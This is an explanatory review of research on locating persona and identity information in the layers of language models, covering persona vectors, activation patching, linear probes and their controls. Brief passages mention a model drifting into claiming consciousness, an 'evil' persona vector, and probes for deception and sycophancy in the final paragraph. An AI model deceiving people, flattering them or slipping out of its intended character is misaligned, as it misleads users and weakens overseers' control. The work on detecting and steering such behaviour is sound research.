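# Locating Identity and Persona Information in the Layers of a Language Model

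## What it means to locate an identity in a layer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. The same network can write in many voices. If a conversation opens with "You are Ada, a ship's doctor", the replies will usually sound like a ship's doctor, and a user who asks for a name will probably get "Ada". The network's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same throughout, so whatever makes it reply as Ada has to be in the temporary numbers it computes as it processes the conversation. Anyone who has the weights can record and examine those temporary numbers.

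Researchers who try to locate an identity in a model mostly ask which layer, or processing step, contains it. Knowing the layer would help developers detect when a model has slipped out of its intended character, or push it back without degrading the text. Existing detectors may also give different results depending on the model's persona. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell true statements from false ones, with no persona in the prompt. When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, the same classifiers gave politically slanted results on contested claims.

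### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Ada sentence might become the eight tokens "You", "are", "Ada", the comma, "a", "ship", "'s" and "doctor". A lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector at each position then passes through the layers in order (32 in that model). Each layer is a transformer block with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

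Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, an update that Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write out as two additions and that fits on one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and the MLP's input is the sum of h(l) and the attention output. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters the attention and the MLP. The vector h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Counting layers from 0, the vector that enters layer 20 is the embedding plus forty outputs, two from each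 of layers 0 to 19.

Information can therefore stay in the stream long after a layer adds it. Suppose the MLP of layer 3 adds a vector marking the medical profession at the token "doctor". Unless a later layer cancels that vector by adding its negative, it is still a term in the sum at layer 20, and a classifier trained on layer-20 activations can detect it even if the sixteen layers in between did nothing with it. Finding information at layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 computed it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) erase old information in this way. They worked out most of their framework on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The additive arithmetic carries over to large models, but experiments are needed to determine how often large models erase what they have written.

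Some evidence is consistent with information persisting across layers. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) used simple classifiers to measure how much information about personality could be extracted from each layer of several open models. The amount rose steeply between about layers 5 and 12 and then levelled off. This plateau would appear if one layer wrote a vector and later layers left it unchanged, but it would also appear if later layers kept refreshing the same information.

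A single layer is also not a sharply distinct unit. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was the first layer, whose removal wrecked the output. They hypothesise that early layers join tokens into entities such as a first and last name, the next layers build up features of those entities, and the second half of the network turns the features into predictions. They describe the boundaries between these stages as fuzzy, so it is probably safest to treat any layer number in this field as approximate.

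Locating identity information requires a token position as well as a layer, because attention in these models only draws on the current and earlier tokens. If a prompt names Ada and then says she is a doctor, no layer at the token "Ada" holds anything about a doctor. At "doctor", the vector can combine the name and the profession. At the end of a user's question fifty tokens later, any information about Ada in the residual stream has arrived there through attention. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two directions of flow, up through the layers at a single token and across the tokens at a single layer. Papers usually report the layer in their headline results and leave the token position to the methods section.

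### Published answers disagree

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied three 32-layer models and found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced persona effects in Llama 3.2 1B to the first few MLPs, acting together with attention in the middle layers. Izawa and colleagues point to a single attention layer in each model, layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

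These claims cannot all be right if they answer the same question, but they concern different models and different kinds of identity, and they use "at a layer" in different senses.

### What counts as an identity

The prompt "You are Ada, a ship's doctor" gives the model both a name and an occupation. The literature uses the word "persona" for either one and for many other things.

A named identity is a particular individual or system identified by name. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) prompts models to be Warren Buffett or Yoda. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses invented people with short biographies, including "Nurse Reyes", a deadpan emergency-room veteran, and "Priya", an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp. A famous name brings associations from the training text, but "Ada"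 brings few, so in the running example the profession probably accounts for most of the persona's effect.

An assigned role is a type of character without a name. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) collected 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and 240 personality traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant". The same trait can apply to many roles, and a ship's doctor could be methodical or flippant. Demographic and political groups are another kind of identity. Poonia and Jain compare an "Asian student" with a "white student", two prompts that differ in a single token, so almost nothing else in the wording can explain a difference between them.

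Lu and colleagues treat the default assistant, the helpful character that answers when nobody has asked for another, as one character among the rest. They find it near one extreme of the main direction along which their roles differ. Every study that subtracts activations without a persona from activations with one, such as Ada, therefore measures the difference between Ada and the assistant. Part of this difference may reflect the shift away from the assistant more than anything about Ada.

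Finally, a model can process text by a certain kind of person without being told to be that person. Cintas and colleagues, for example, have their models read statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much". The equivalent for Ada would be a page of her diary. It is not yet known whether recognising a doctor's prose and answering as a doctor rely on the same activations, and one small experiment gives reason for caution. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into claiming consciousness, and held the model's own turns near the assistant end of the direction that Lu's team had found. This hardly changed the readings on the user's turns. The researchers interpret the result to mean that the same direction describes the user while the model reads and the model's own character while it writes. They call the finding preliminary, and it comes from a single conversation.

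Instructing a model to play a role does not guarantee that it will, either. Lu and colleagues had a second model judge each reply, and separated replies that fully assumed a role from those in which the model still identified as an AI. For roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, the models they tested typically offered the expertise but still called themselves language models. A ship's doctor is a similar role, so activations labeled "Ada" might come from replies in her voice or from replies in which the assistant uses medical vocabulary.

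### Five claims behind one layer number

Suppose a study concludes that Ada is "at layer 20". That could mean any of the following.

1. A classifier can read the identity there: given layer-20 activations, it can tell Ada from other identities.
2. The identity dominates the differences there: of all the ways in which layer-20 activations vary, a large share depends on who the model is supposed to be.
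3. The arrangement of identities matches the world there: Ada lies near nurses and surgeons and far from pirates, roughly as surveys or human ratings would place them.
4. Layer 20 writes the identity: its attention part or its MLP adds information that the stream at that token did not contain before.
5. Later computation uses the identity from there: a change to the activations at layer 20 changes whether the replies are Ada's.

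Readability is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. The word "Ada" is in the prompt, so at that token a classifier can succeed using the embedding alone, before any layer has run. To show that the model has carried information about the identity forward, the classifier must succeed at a position where the wording is the same for every identity.

A readable difference can also be small, because a classifier needs only a consistent difference. A plot along the directions of greatest spread instead shows whatever varies most, which may be the topic of the question. Work on personality traits suggests that a difference can become readable before it becomes large. *Probing then Editing* reports that traits become readable at around layers 5 to 12. *DPN-LE* (2026) plotted activations for high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits along their directions of greatest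 spread. The two groups separated from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B, counting from 0, and the separation became clearer with depth. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers used different prompts and *DPN-LE* recorded activations inside the MLPs. The "final third" answer is also about where a difference dominates the activations.

A match with the world requires more than separation. Activations could distinguish Ada, a surgeon and a pirate while placing all three equally far apart. Kozlowski and colleagues tested for a match with political personas. They built 33 axes of meaning, such as good–bad and soft–hard, and measured how the angles between the axes changed when the persona switched from conservative to liberal. They then measured the same change between two simple word-embedding models, one trained on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts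 and campaign emails. Three-quarters of the way through the network, the two sets of changes correlated at 0.64 on average across eight language models. In their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, persona-consistent structure appeared only after the halfway point. The test compared how other concepts are arranged under each persona, rather than how the personas themselves are arranged.

A model can write identity information more than once. An early MLP might build up medical associations at the token "doctor", and the attention part of a middle layer might then copy them to the position where the reply begins. Both steps add new information about Ada at their positions. The findings that point to early MLPs and to a single attention layer could therefore in principle both be true of one model, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of persona. *Beyond Static Personas*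 (2026) counted the neurons that respond differently to opposed personality prompts and found them most concentrated in the middle layers. This count comes closest to a claim about writing, but a neuron can respond to an identity without passing on anything that affects the reply.

For control, the most important claim is that the model uses the identity information in a layer, and this claim can be false even where the information is plainly present. Sun and colleagues tested it in Llama-3.1-8B through the key and value vectors, which every attention part stores for each token so that later tokens can retrieve information from it. They generated replies under the Nurse Reyes prompt and overwrote the stored vectors, one band of layers at a time, with vectors from a run as Priya. The stored values then closely resembled Priya's in every band, as an overwrite more or less guarantees, but the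 effect on the replies varied. With layers 1–8 replaced (counting from 0), practically none of Priya's typical words appeared. With layers 9–20 replaced, the replies contained 15.5 of them per hundred words, in reasonably varied text. Replacing layers 21–31 gave 10.5, but the text collapsed into repetition. The evidence is limited to one pair of personas, chosen because they lie far apart, and ten samples of at most fifty tokens for each condition. The transplanted vectors also carried the words that Priya had already produced, as well as her description.

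There may be no single layer or token at which a model uses persona information. Xu gave Gemma-2-2B-IT occupational personas such as engineer and doctor, then subtracted the persona's contribution from the layer 14 activation at the last token of the prompt. Words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 replies, compared with 16 with no intervention and 1 when the prompt omitted the persona text. Xu also tried the reverse, inserting the complete activation from a persona prompt into a prompt without the persona. The median divergence from the persona's predictions fell only from 3.05 to 2.64, where zero would be a perfect match. Xu's explanation is that each new token attends back to the words of the persona description. The model can use "Ada" and "doctor" again, at many layers, for every word of Ada's reply, so an experiment on one layer and one token may miss most of what keeps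 her in character.

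## How the activations are recorded

Before comparing layers, researchers have to choose the prompts, the token at which to record activations, and the baseline to measure them against. These choices can change the layer at which an identity seems to appear, even when the model and the identity stay the same.

### From prompts to a persona vector

Lu and colleagues had another model write five system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) for each of their 275 roles. They paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, so every role produced 1,200 replies. Varying the wording matters because the template itself affects the activations. If the only prompt were "You are Ada, a ship's doctor", nobody could tell whether a difference came from Ada's character or from the word "ship". The template can also change how survey groups are arranged inside a model, as the section on outside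 profiles describes.

The form of the request also affects the resulting vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B before it had learned to follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text. They also tried other ways of eliciting the same traits, and all of them gave vectors that could change the model's behaviour, but each brought out different aspects of the trait.

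After the model answers, a second model usually grades the replies, and the researchers discard those that don't show the persona. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts traits such as altruism from Qwen2.5-7B, keeps a pair of replies only if one scores at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the other scores below 50. Filtering can introduce a bias. If the model stays in character as Ada mainly when the question is medical, the remaining replies will mostly be about medicine, and a comparison with unfiltered replies will partly measure the topic. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting activations within pairs of replies to the same question, as *Persona Vectors in Games* does.

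The remaining steps are arithmetic. At each layer l, the researchers average the activations recorded with the persona and subtract the average recorded for a baseline:

v(l) = mean of h(l) with the persona − mean of h(l) for the baseline

This is the difference-in-means formula, and v(l) is the persona vector at layer l. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of runs have in common, such as the questions and the fixed wording. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and the means were (5, 2) for Ada and (3, 2) for the baseline, Ada's vector would be (2, 0). Several of the papers covered here adapt the procedure from Chen and colleagues' work on steering character traits.

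The recording point inside a layer also matters. Lu and colleagues record the residual stream after the MLP has added its output. Izawa and colleagues also record the attention and MLP outputs before they join the stream, which isolates each one's contribution.

The baseline determines what the vector describes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues subtract the opposite persona, so their "evil" vector runs from harmless to evil. A ship's doctor has no obvious opposite, so studies of roles tend to subtract either the activations of the model without a persona or the average over many roles. The two baselines can give different results. Suppose every role moves the activations away from the assistant by the same vector s, and Ada's role adds its own vector a. Subtracting the no-persona activations leaves s + a. Subtracting the average role leaves roughly a, if the other roles' individual vectors cancel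 out. If s were large in the middle layers and a only near the end, the first baseline would place Ada in the middle of the network and the second near the end.

Roles differ in how far they move from the assistant, so subtracting the average role removes only part of the shift. After Lu and colleagues subtracted it, the main direction along which the roles differed still pointed roughly the same way as the line from the average role to the assistant. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in all three of their models (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

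### The name, the end of the prompt and the reply

Suppose three prompts ask the same question, but the first introduces the model as Ada, the second as a pirate and the third as a judge. A researcher could plot the differences between the three prompts' activations at every layer, and the curve would depend on which token the activations were recorded at.

The embeddings already differ at the name or role word, so the curve there starts above zero. The early layers then add what the model associates with each word. Poonia and Jain found signs that this step matters for the answer. They ran Llama 3.2 1B with one student identity and replaced the output of an MLP with its output for another identity. In the first MLP layer, replacing the output at the identity token alone had nearly the same effect as replacing it at every token. In later MLPs, the effect of replacing it only at the identity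 token faded quickly.

The last token of the prompt is the same for all three identities, so the curve there starts at zero and rises only as attention brings in information from the name. The architecture does not confine this transfer to one layer. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 routes by which the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B can draw on the previous 100 tokens (100 tokens × 80 layers × 8 heads).

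The later part of the middle layers seems to be important for factual knowledge. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) describes experiments that block the final token's access to the subject of a factual statement, in GPT-2 and in two models with a different architecture, Mamba. Blocking this access in the "late-intermediate" layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. If identity information moves between tokens in the same way, the curve at the last prompt token would rise well after the curve at the name, though findings about facts may not apply to personas.

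In the reply, the pirate may write "aye" where Ada writes "pulse", so the curve again starts above zero, this time because of the text the model has already produced. Many researchers still prefer to average over the reply, because no single token dominates and the recording covers the model as it plays the persona. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes vectors from the prompt average, the reply average and the last prompt token, but uses the reply average in its experiments. Lu's team, Moskvoretskii's team and *Persona Vectors in Games* also average over the reply. Vectors computed this way mix the persona with the vocabulary and style of its text.

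Lu and colleagues took the replies that the finished Gemma 2 27B had written in its roles and ran them through the base model, the version from before assistant training. The main directions of difference between roles were nearly identical in the two models. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns these directions in its initial training. But the base model was reading replies that another model had written, so its activations might reflect how the text of a role such as a pirate looks as much as any character the base model was playing.

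### Adding a persona to a task

Averaging over questions assumes that Ada contributes roughly the same vector whatever the model has to do. Xu tested this in *As X, Do Y* with four prompts for every combination of persona and task: a baseline persona with a baseline task, the persona alone, the task alone, and both together. The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person", which is itself a mild character. From the four activations at one layer and token, Xu computed

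persona effect = h(persona, baseline task) − h(baseline persona, baseline task)

task effect = h(baseline persona, task) − h(baseline persona, baseline task)

If the effects of the two add up, the activation for both together should equal the baseline activation plus the two effects. Xu replaced the real activation with this sum and measured how far the model's predictions over the next ten tokens moved from those of the untouched run. Xu used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions match.

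In Gemma-2-2B-IT, with four famous characters and three tasks, the sum worked well in the earlier layers and then deteriorated. The median divergence at the last prompt token was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. One token later, at the first token of the reply, the layer 14 divergence was 0.049. The general pattern was the same in two small Qwen2.5 models, and in a larger set of eight occupational personas and six tasks tested on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model. Xu concludes that persona and task are approximately additive in a band of early to middle layers, around the transition from prompt to answer.

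The low values in early layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the persona description stays in the prompt. Replacing one activation may therefore do little harm whatever the replacement contains, as Xu's subtraction experiment at layer 14 suggests. A fairer test would compare the sum, at each layer, with a replacement that leaves out the persona effect.

The directions of the vectors are separate evidence that the persona and task effects roughly add. With the occupational personas, the combined effect at layer 14 had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 with the sum of the two effects at the last prompt token. The two effects had a similarity of only 0.17 with each other, so the sum did not fit merely because both pointed the same way. It seems reasonable to treat a persona vector from this region as a summary across tasks, but in later layers the average over questions may fit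 none of them well.

### The same text under three labels

To remove the influence of style, researchers can keep the text the same and change only whose text it is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* using the labels that mark each message in a chat as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. They placed the same short, neutral descriptions under each label in 25 open-weight models. Identity here means only whether a message counts as the model's own, regardless of whether the model wrote it.

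Their main measure is a ratio of distances between activations for the same text:

R = distance(user, system) ÷ average of distance(assistant, user) and distance(assistant, system)

When R is small, the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version stands apart. The researchers also computed the equivalent ratios for the user and system versions. A layer passes if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80 per cent of 75 test texts. This criterion measures consistency, so a layer can pass even if the difference is fairly small. The researchers say a model has a "self-index" if a layer beyond the first third of the network passes, and 13 of the 25 models have one.

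They recorded activations at two positions, the average over the message and the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins. The number of layers that pass can differ sharply between them:

| Model | Average over the message | Start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 30 of 64 | 59 of 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
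| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the DeepSeek model, the self-index can be found in every layer at the start of the reply but in none during the message, so a study that recorded only one of the two would miss this difference.

A second measure compares the size of the difference in the last third of the message with its size in the first third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own message and an outside one kept 99 per cent of its size, while the difference between user and system messages kept 50 per cent. The difference made by changing one ordinary word in an introductory sentence, such as "hospital" to "school", kept 39 per cent. Averaging over many tokens therefore weakens differences that fade more than those that persist.

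The third measure compares next-token predictions. In the seven models that could identify their own messages, the gap in predictions between own and outside messages was typically about five times the gap between user and system messages. All seven models had a self-index.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six models along the eight directions in each layer that best separated assistant from user messages. Giving a model's own message the user's values along these directions cut the rate at which the model claimed to have written it to 7 per cent or less. In Qwen3.8-27B and the two gpt-oss models, edits before the last third of the layers produced most of the effect, although the difference between assistant and user messages was still present in the last third.

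The formatting can vary even when the text is fixed. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. When the researchers removed the block and ran the model without reasoning, only 9 of the 64 layers still passed when measured at the message, and none passed at the start of the reply. The probability that the model claimed its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, 51 layers still passed at the message and 31 at the start of the reply, so the block explains much of the result without reasoning but less of it with reasoning.

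The same design would work for Ada. A researcher could run one fixed reply through the model twice, once after Ada's prompt and once after the pirate's. Any difference in the activations at the reply's tokens would have to come from the prompt.

### Layers borrowed from earlier papers

Many studies record every layer but analyse only one. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026; a different group from *As X, Do Y*) recorded about 2,000 personas (1,500 synthetic descriptions and 500 literary characters) in each of three models. Each persona answered 40 questions adapted from personality questionnaires. The study took the activation at the last token of each reply, subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona, and averaged the 40 differences. This removes the effect of the question but not the effect of the text the persona wrote.

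They took their candidate layers from earlier work, including Poonia and Jain's. To choose among them, they measured how often a persona's activations were closer to those of a persona that behaved similarly than to those of one that behaved differently. Chance would give 50 per cent. The highest-scoring layer was 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 14 in Mistral-7B.

The borrowed range is hard to justify from Poonia and Jain's results. Their main model has only 16 layers, and they found effects in MLPs 1–3 and attention layers 9–11. Those MLPs are outside the range, and the attention layers correspond in relative depth to roughly layers 18–22 of a 32-layer model. *PersonaManifold* also gives the range as 12–20 in one place and 12–16 in another. If the search stopped at 16, two of the three models peaked at the last layer searched, and their true peaks might be in later layers. The paper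 describes all three models as having 32 layers, but Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so layer 16 is proportionally deeper in that model than in Llama.

A coarser comparison partly addresses these concerns. In Llama, layers 12–16 scored 68.2 per cent, against 63.1 for layers 4–8 and 65.8 for layers 20–24, and the other two models showed the same order. The middle layers seem to be best on this score, but their margin over the deeper layers is only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. In addition, the score measures whether distances between personas match behaviour, so an early layer that writes the identity could score badly, and so could a late layer where personas lie far apart in an arrangement unrelated to how they behave.

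Other papers narrow the choice of layers further. *Persona Matters* uses one layer at about half the depth of each model, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues use layer 16 or 20. Both chose these layers because earlier studies had found such layers effective for steering. When several papers report results from the middle layers, some of their agreement comes from this shared choice and shouldn't count as independent evidence about where personas are.

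## Linear probes at every layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as the character a model is playing, from the activations at one layer. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer without changing the model's weights, then test each probe on new examples and plot accuracy against depth. The curve shows where identity information is readable, which is the weakest of the five claims someone might mean by naming a layer.

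### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations under prompts for Ada, a pirate and a judge. The probe for layer l has a list of weights w(k) and a constant b(k) for each identity k. It multiplies each number in the activation by the matching weight, adds up the products and the constant, and converts the three resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

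s(k) = w(k) · h(l) + b(k)

P(k) = exp(s(k)) ÷ sum of exp(s(j)) over all identities j

Softmax converts scores of 2 for Ada, 1 for the pirate and 0 for the judge into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct identity gets a high probability. With two labels, the softmax probe is equivalent to logistic regression, which most of the studies below use.

Activations often contain more numbers than the researcher has examples. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit a few hundred training labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training examples means very little. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out examples, and most also penalise large weights, which is known as regularisation. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, minimised

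prediction error + λ × sum of the squared weights

where a larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. Their probes predicted features of a story, such as whether a character had acted intentionally, rather than a persona. Some labels were much more common than others, so they averaged the accuracy on the two labels. Always guessing the commoner label then scores only 50 per cent.

Held-out examples don't rule out memorisation if the same names appear in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a meaningless task, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. They then compute

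selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

To adapt this to identities, a researcher could invent 40 names, give each a profession, and randomly assign each to team A or team B. If a probe scores 95 per cent at telling medical from non-medical characters, and the same kind of probe scores 90 per cent on the teams, selectivity is only 5 points. Because the teams are random, the second probe can only have learned them name by name, and the first may have learned the professions the same way. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2022) adds that even an accurate probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

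### The name is already in the prompt

Recording activations at a token that is the same for every identity prevents a probe from reading the name from that token's embedding, but attention can copy the name to that position as early as the first layer.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) reports probes on Laya, a small 28-layer model that chooses between answer options instead of writing text. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. Laya scores each option from a marker token, which is the same for every option. At layer 0 (the first layer), a probe on the marker's activation could already identify the option's name with at least 90 per cent accuracy in all five versions of the model tested. These names label answers rather than people, and Laya's tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, but a chat model could copy "Ada" forward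 to the end of a prompt just as early.

Information from the descriptions became prominent in later layers. The researchers moved each name onto another option's description and trained two more probes at every layer, one to predict which option had the correct name and one to predict which had the correct description. They tested both on sets of options whose names and descriptions were not in the training data. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a correct option above an incorrect one. In three versions of the model, the description probe's score first exceeded the name probe's by at least 0.1 at layer 13 or 14. In the other two versions, it never exceeded the name probe's score by that much.

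The contrast between layer 0 and layer 13 partly reflects a difference in the tasks. Identifying a name only requires copying a word, whereas judging whether a description is correct requires comparing it with the text. Similarly, a probe for Ada's name may succeed from the first layer, while a probe for something that follows from her being a ship's doctor, such as whether she would know how to set a bone, may succeed only in later layers.

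Khan and colleagues also show that a probe's accuracy at decoding a name is a poor guide to how much the model uses that name. A version of Laya fine-tuned on ordinary examples followed the name on 59 per cent of the swapped questions, while a version whose training included randomised names did so on 11 per cent. Yet the name probe's accuracy differed between the two versions by at most 0.1 percentage points at any layer.

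### Controls for names and wording

One remedy is to test the probe on names it has never seen. The label then has to be something that several names share, such as a medical profession, rather than a single name like "Ada". If a probe trained on Ada and nineteen other characters also correctly classifies a new doctor called Tomas, it hasn't simply memorised the names. It could still be relying on the word "doctor", so the test prompts should also paraphrase the description, for example as "treats the crew's fevers and sets their broken bones". A probe that succeeds on these prompts has to use something closer to the meaning.

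The most detailed persona example is a study of nationality by Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They had Gemma-3-4b-it write introductions to research articles in the role of British or Chinese academics. They combined 45 templates with six persona descriptions, which varied nationality, language of instruction and academic role, and so obtained 270 texts. At each layer they averaged the activations over the generated text, leaving out the prompt, and trained logistic probes on 216 of the texts. They chose the best layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set, and only then used the remaining 54 texts. Layer 18 was best for all three attributes:

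| | Nationality | Language of instruction | Academic role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated accuracy | 96.8% | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy on the 54 held-out texts | 100% | 87.0% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy with shuffled labels | 49.9% | 50.4% | 57.5% |
| Selectivity (points) | 46.9 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| Classifier using only the words of the texts | 37.1% | 41.7% | 67.6% |

Jackson and colleagues count 35 layers in the model, while Kozlowski and colleagues count 34. The larger count probably includes the embedding as layer 0. If so, "layer 18" in that numbering is the output of layer 17 when the embedding is excluded and numbering starts at 0.

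The shuffled-label row comes from retraining the probe 100 times on randomly reassigned nationalities. This checks for errors in the procedure, but it is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and every feature of the text, including the word "Chinese", so the score on held-out texts should fall to about chance whether or not the real probe relies on that word. The selectivity of 46.9 points is therefore little more than accuracy minus 50 per cent. For academic role, 50 per cent is too low a baseline, because four of the six personas are postdocs and always guessing "postdoc" would score 67 per cent.

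Splitting the data by template is a stricter test, because texts from one template share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jackson and colleagues divided their templates into three families, then trained the nationality probe on one and tested it on another. Five of the six combinations scored above 84 per cent. The sixth, with training on the basic templates and testing on the more theoretical ones, scored 59 per cent. The probe usually works on new topics, but the six persona descriptions were the same in every family, so the probe was never tested on new wording for a nationality.

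Yu and colleagues applied the same principle to their stories by holding out one type of scenario at a time, such as food-allergy incidents, and training on the other seven. They also trained separate probes for the English and Chinese versions, so that no translation of a test story could appear in the training data. Even so, the probes for intention and obligation reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Accuracy generally rose from the early to the middle layers and then stayed high.

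A lexical baseline shows how much of this the words alone could explain. In the nationality study, the word-based classifier scored only 37 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A likely reason is the balanced design. Each template produced three British and three Chinese texts, so when one British text is held out, most of the remaining texts on its topic are Chinese. A classifier that relies on topic words will then tend to guess the wrong nationality. The low score therefore doesn't rule out nationality cues in the wording.

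The baseline also covers only the generated text. The persona description was still in the prompt while the model wrote, so attention could bring the word "Chinese" into the activations at every later token. Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences between complete British and Chinese texts in sentence structure, hedging or other markers of stance. They conclude that the model represents cultural differences in rhetoric that barely show in its writing. But their results would look much the same if the model were only carrying the nationality word forward. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could run the finished texts through the model again without the persona description, so that any remaining accuracy would have to come from the prose.

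Yu and colleagues' lexical baseline has the opposite gap, since it covers the story but leaves out the reasoning the model writes before giving its verdict. The probes use the activation from which the model predicts that verdict, so if the model has already written that a character acted deliberately, the probe may be picking up that statement. The probes outperform the baseline in most layers of the three larger models, but part of the advantage could come from words the baseline leaves out. For a probe of Ada's replies, the baseline should include the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

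### Testing a probe under another persona

All these controls concern probes that predict an identity. Researchers can also train a probe for another property, such as truth, and test whether it still works when the persona changes. This shows whether different personas share a representation of that property, and sometimes at what depth the persona begins to affect it.

Kozlowski and colleagues trained their truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, with no persona in the prompt. They held out all the statements from 230 articles for testing. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on these statements was 94 to 99 per cent without a persona and stayed high under both political personas, except that one type of probe fell from 97 to 88 per cent under the conservative persona. For contested claims that liberals usually endorse, however, the standard linear probe's median probability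 of "true" was 86 per cent with no persona, 98 per cent with the liberal persona and well below 50 per cent with the conservative one.

The researchers repeated this at several depths in eight models. The gap between the personas was close to zero in the early layers and appeared by roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the way through. The words "liberal" and "conservative" were in the prompt from the start, but they couldn't produce a high score by themselves because the probes weren't trained to predict the persona. The researchers also averaged the gap over claims from both political sides, so the effect would largely cancel out if a persona just pushed every statement towards "true". The curve is therefore better evidence about depth than most identity probes provide. However, it shows where a persona changes the reading of a claim, and the persona itself may be represented earlier.

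The choice of layer needs more caution. For the main Llama 3.1 8B probes, Kozlowski and colleagues chose layers using separate validation statements. In the eight-model comparison, they chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the ordinary test statements, so, as they note, those accuracies don't independently validate the choice. They didn't use the contested claims to choose these layers. Counting from 1, the selected layers ranged from about halfway through the network (layer 41 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B) to just over nine-tenths (layer 33 of 36 in Qwen3 8B).

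Preferences provide a harder test of transfer, because a change of persona can reverse them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted the choices of very different personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to run opposite to the assistant's. A probe that had only learned which tasks the assistant likes should get most of the evil persona's choices wrong, so the result suggests that some of the same activations track the current character's preferences. It is less clear how much the personas share, because the conference abstract describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", whereas the preprint claims only that some preference information transfers.

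In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) averaged the activations of Llama 3.2-3B as it answered questions in deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They found the three directions along which these averages varied most, and trained deception probes on an activation's position along those directions instead of on the full activation. They did the same for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Across ten datasets, these probes usually transferred better from one dataset to another than probes trained on the full activation, though some did worse on the dataset they had been trained on.

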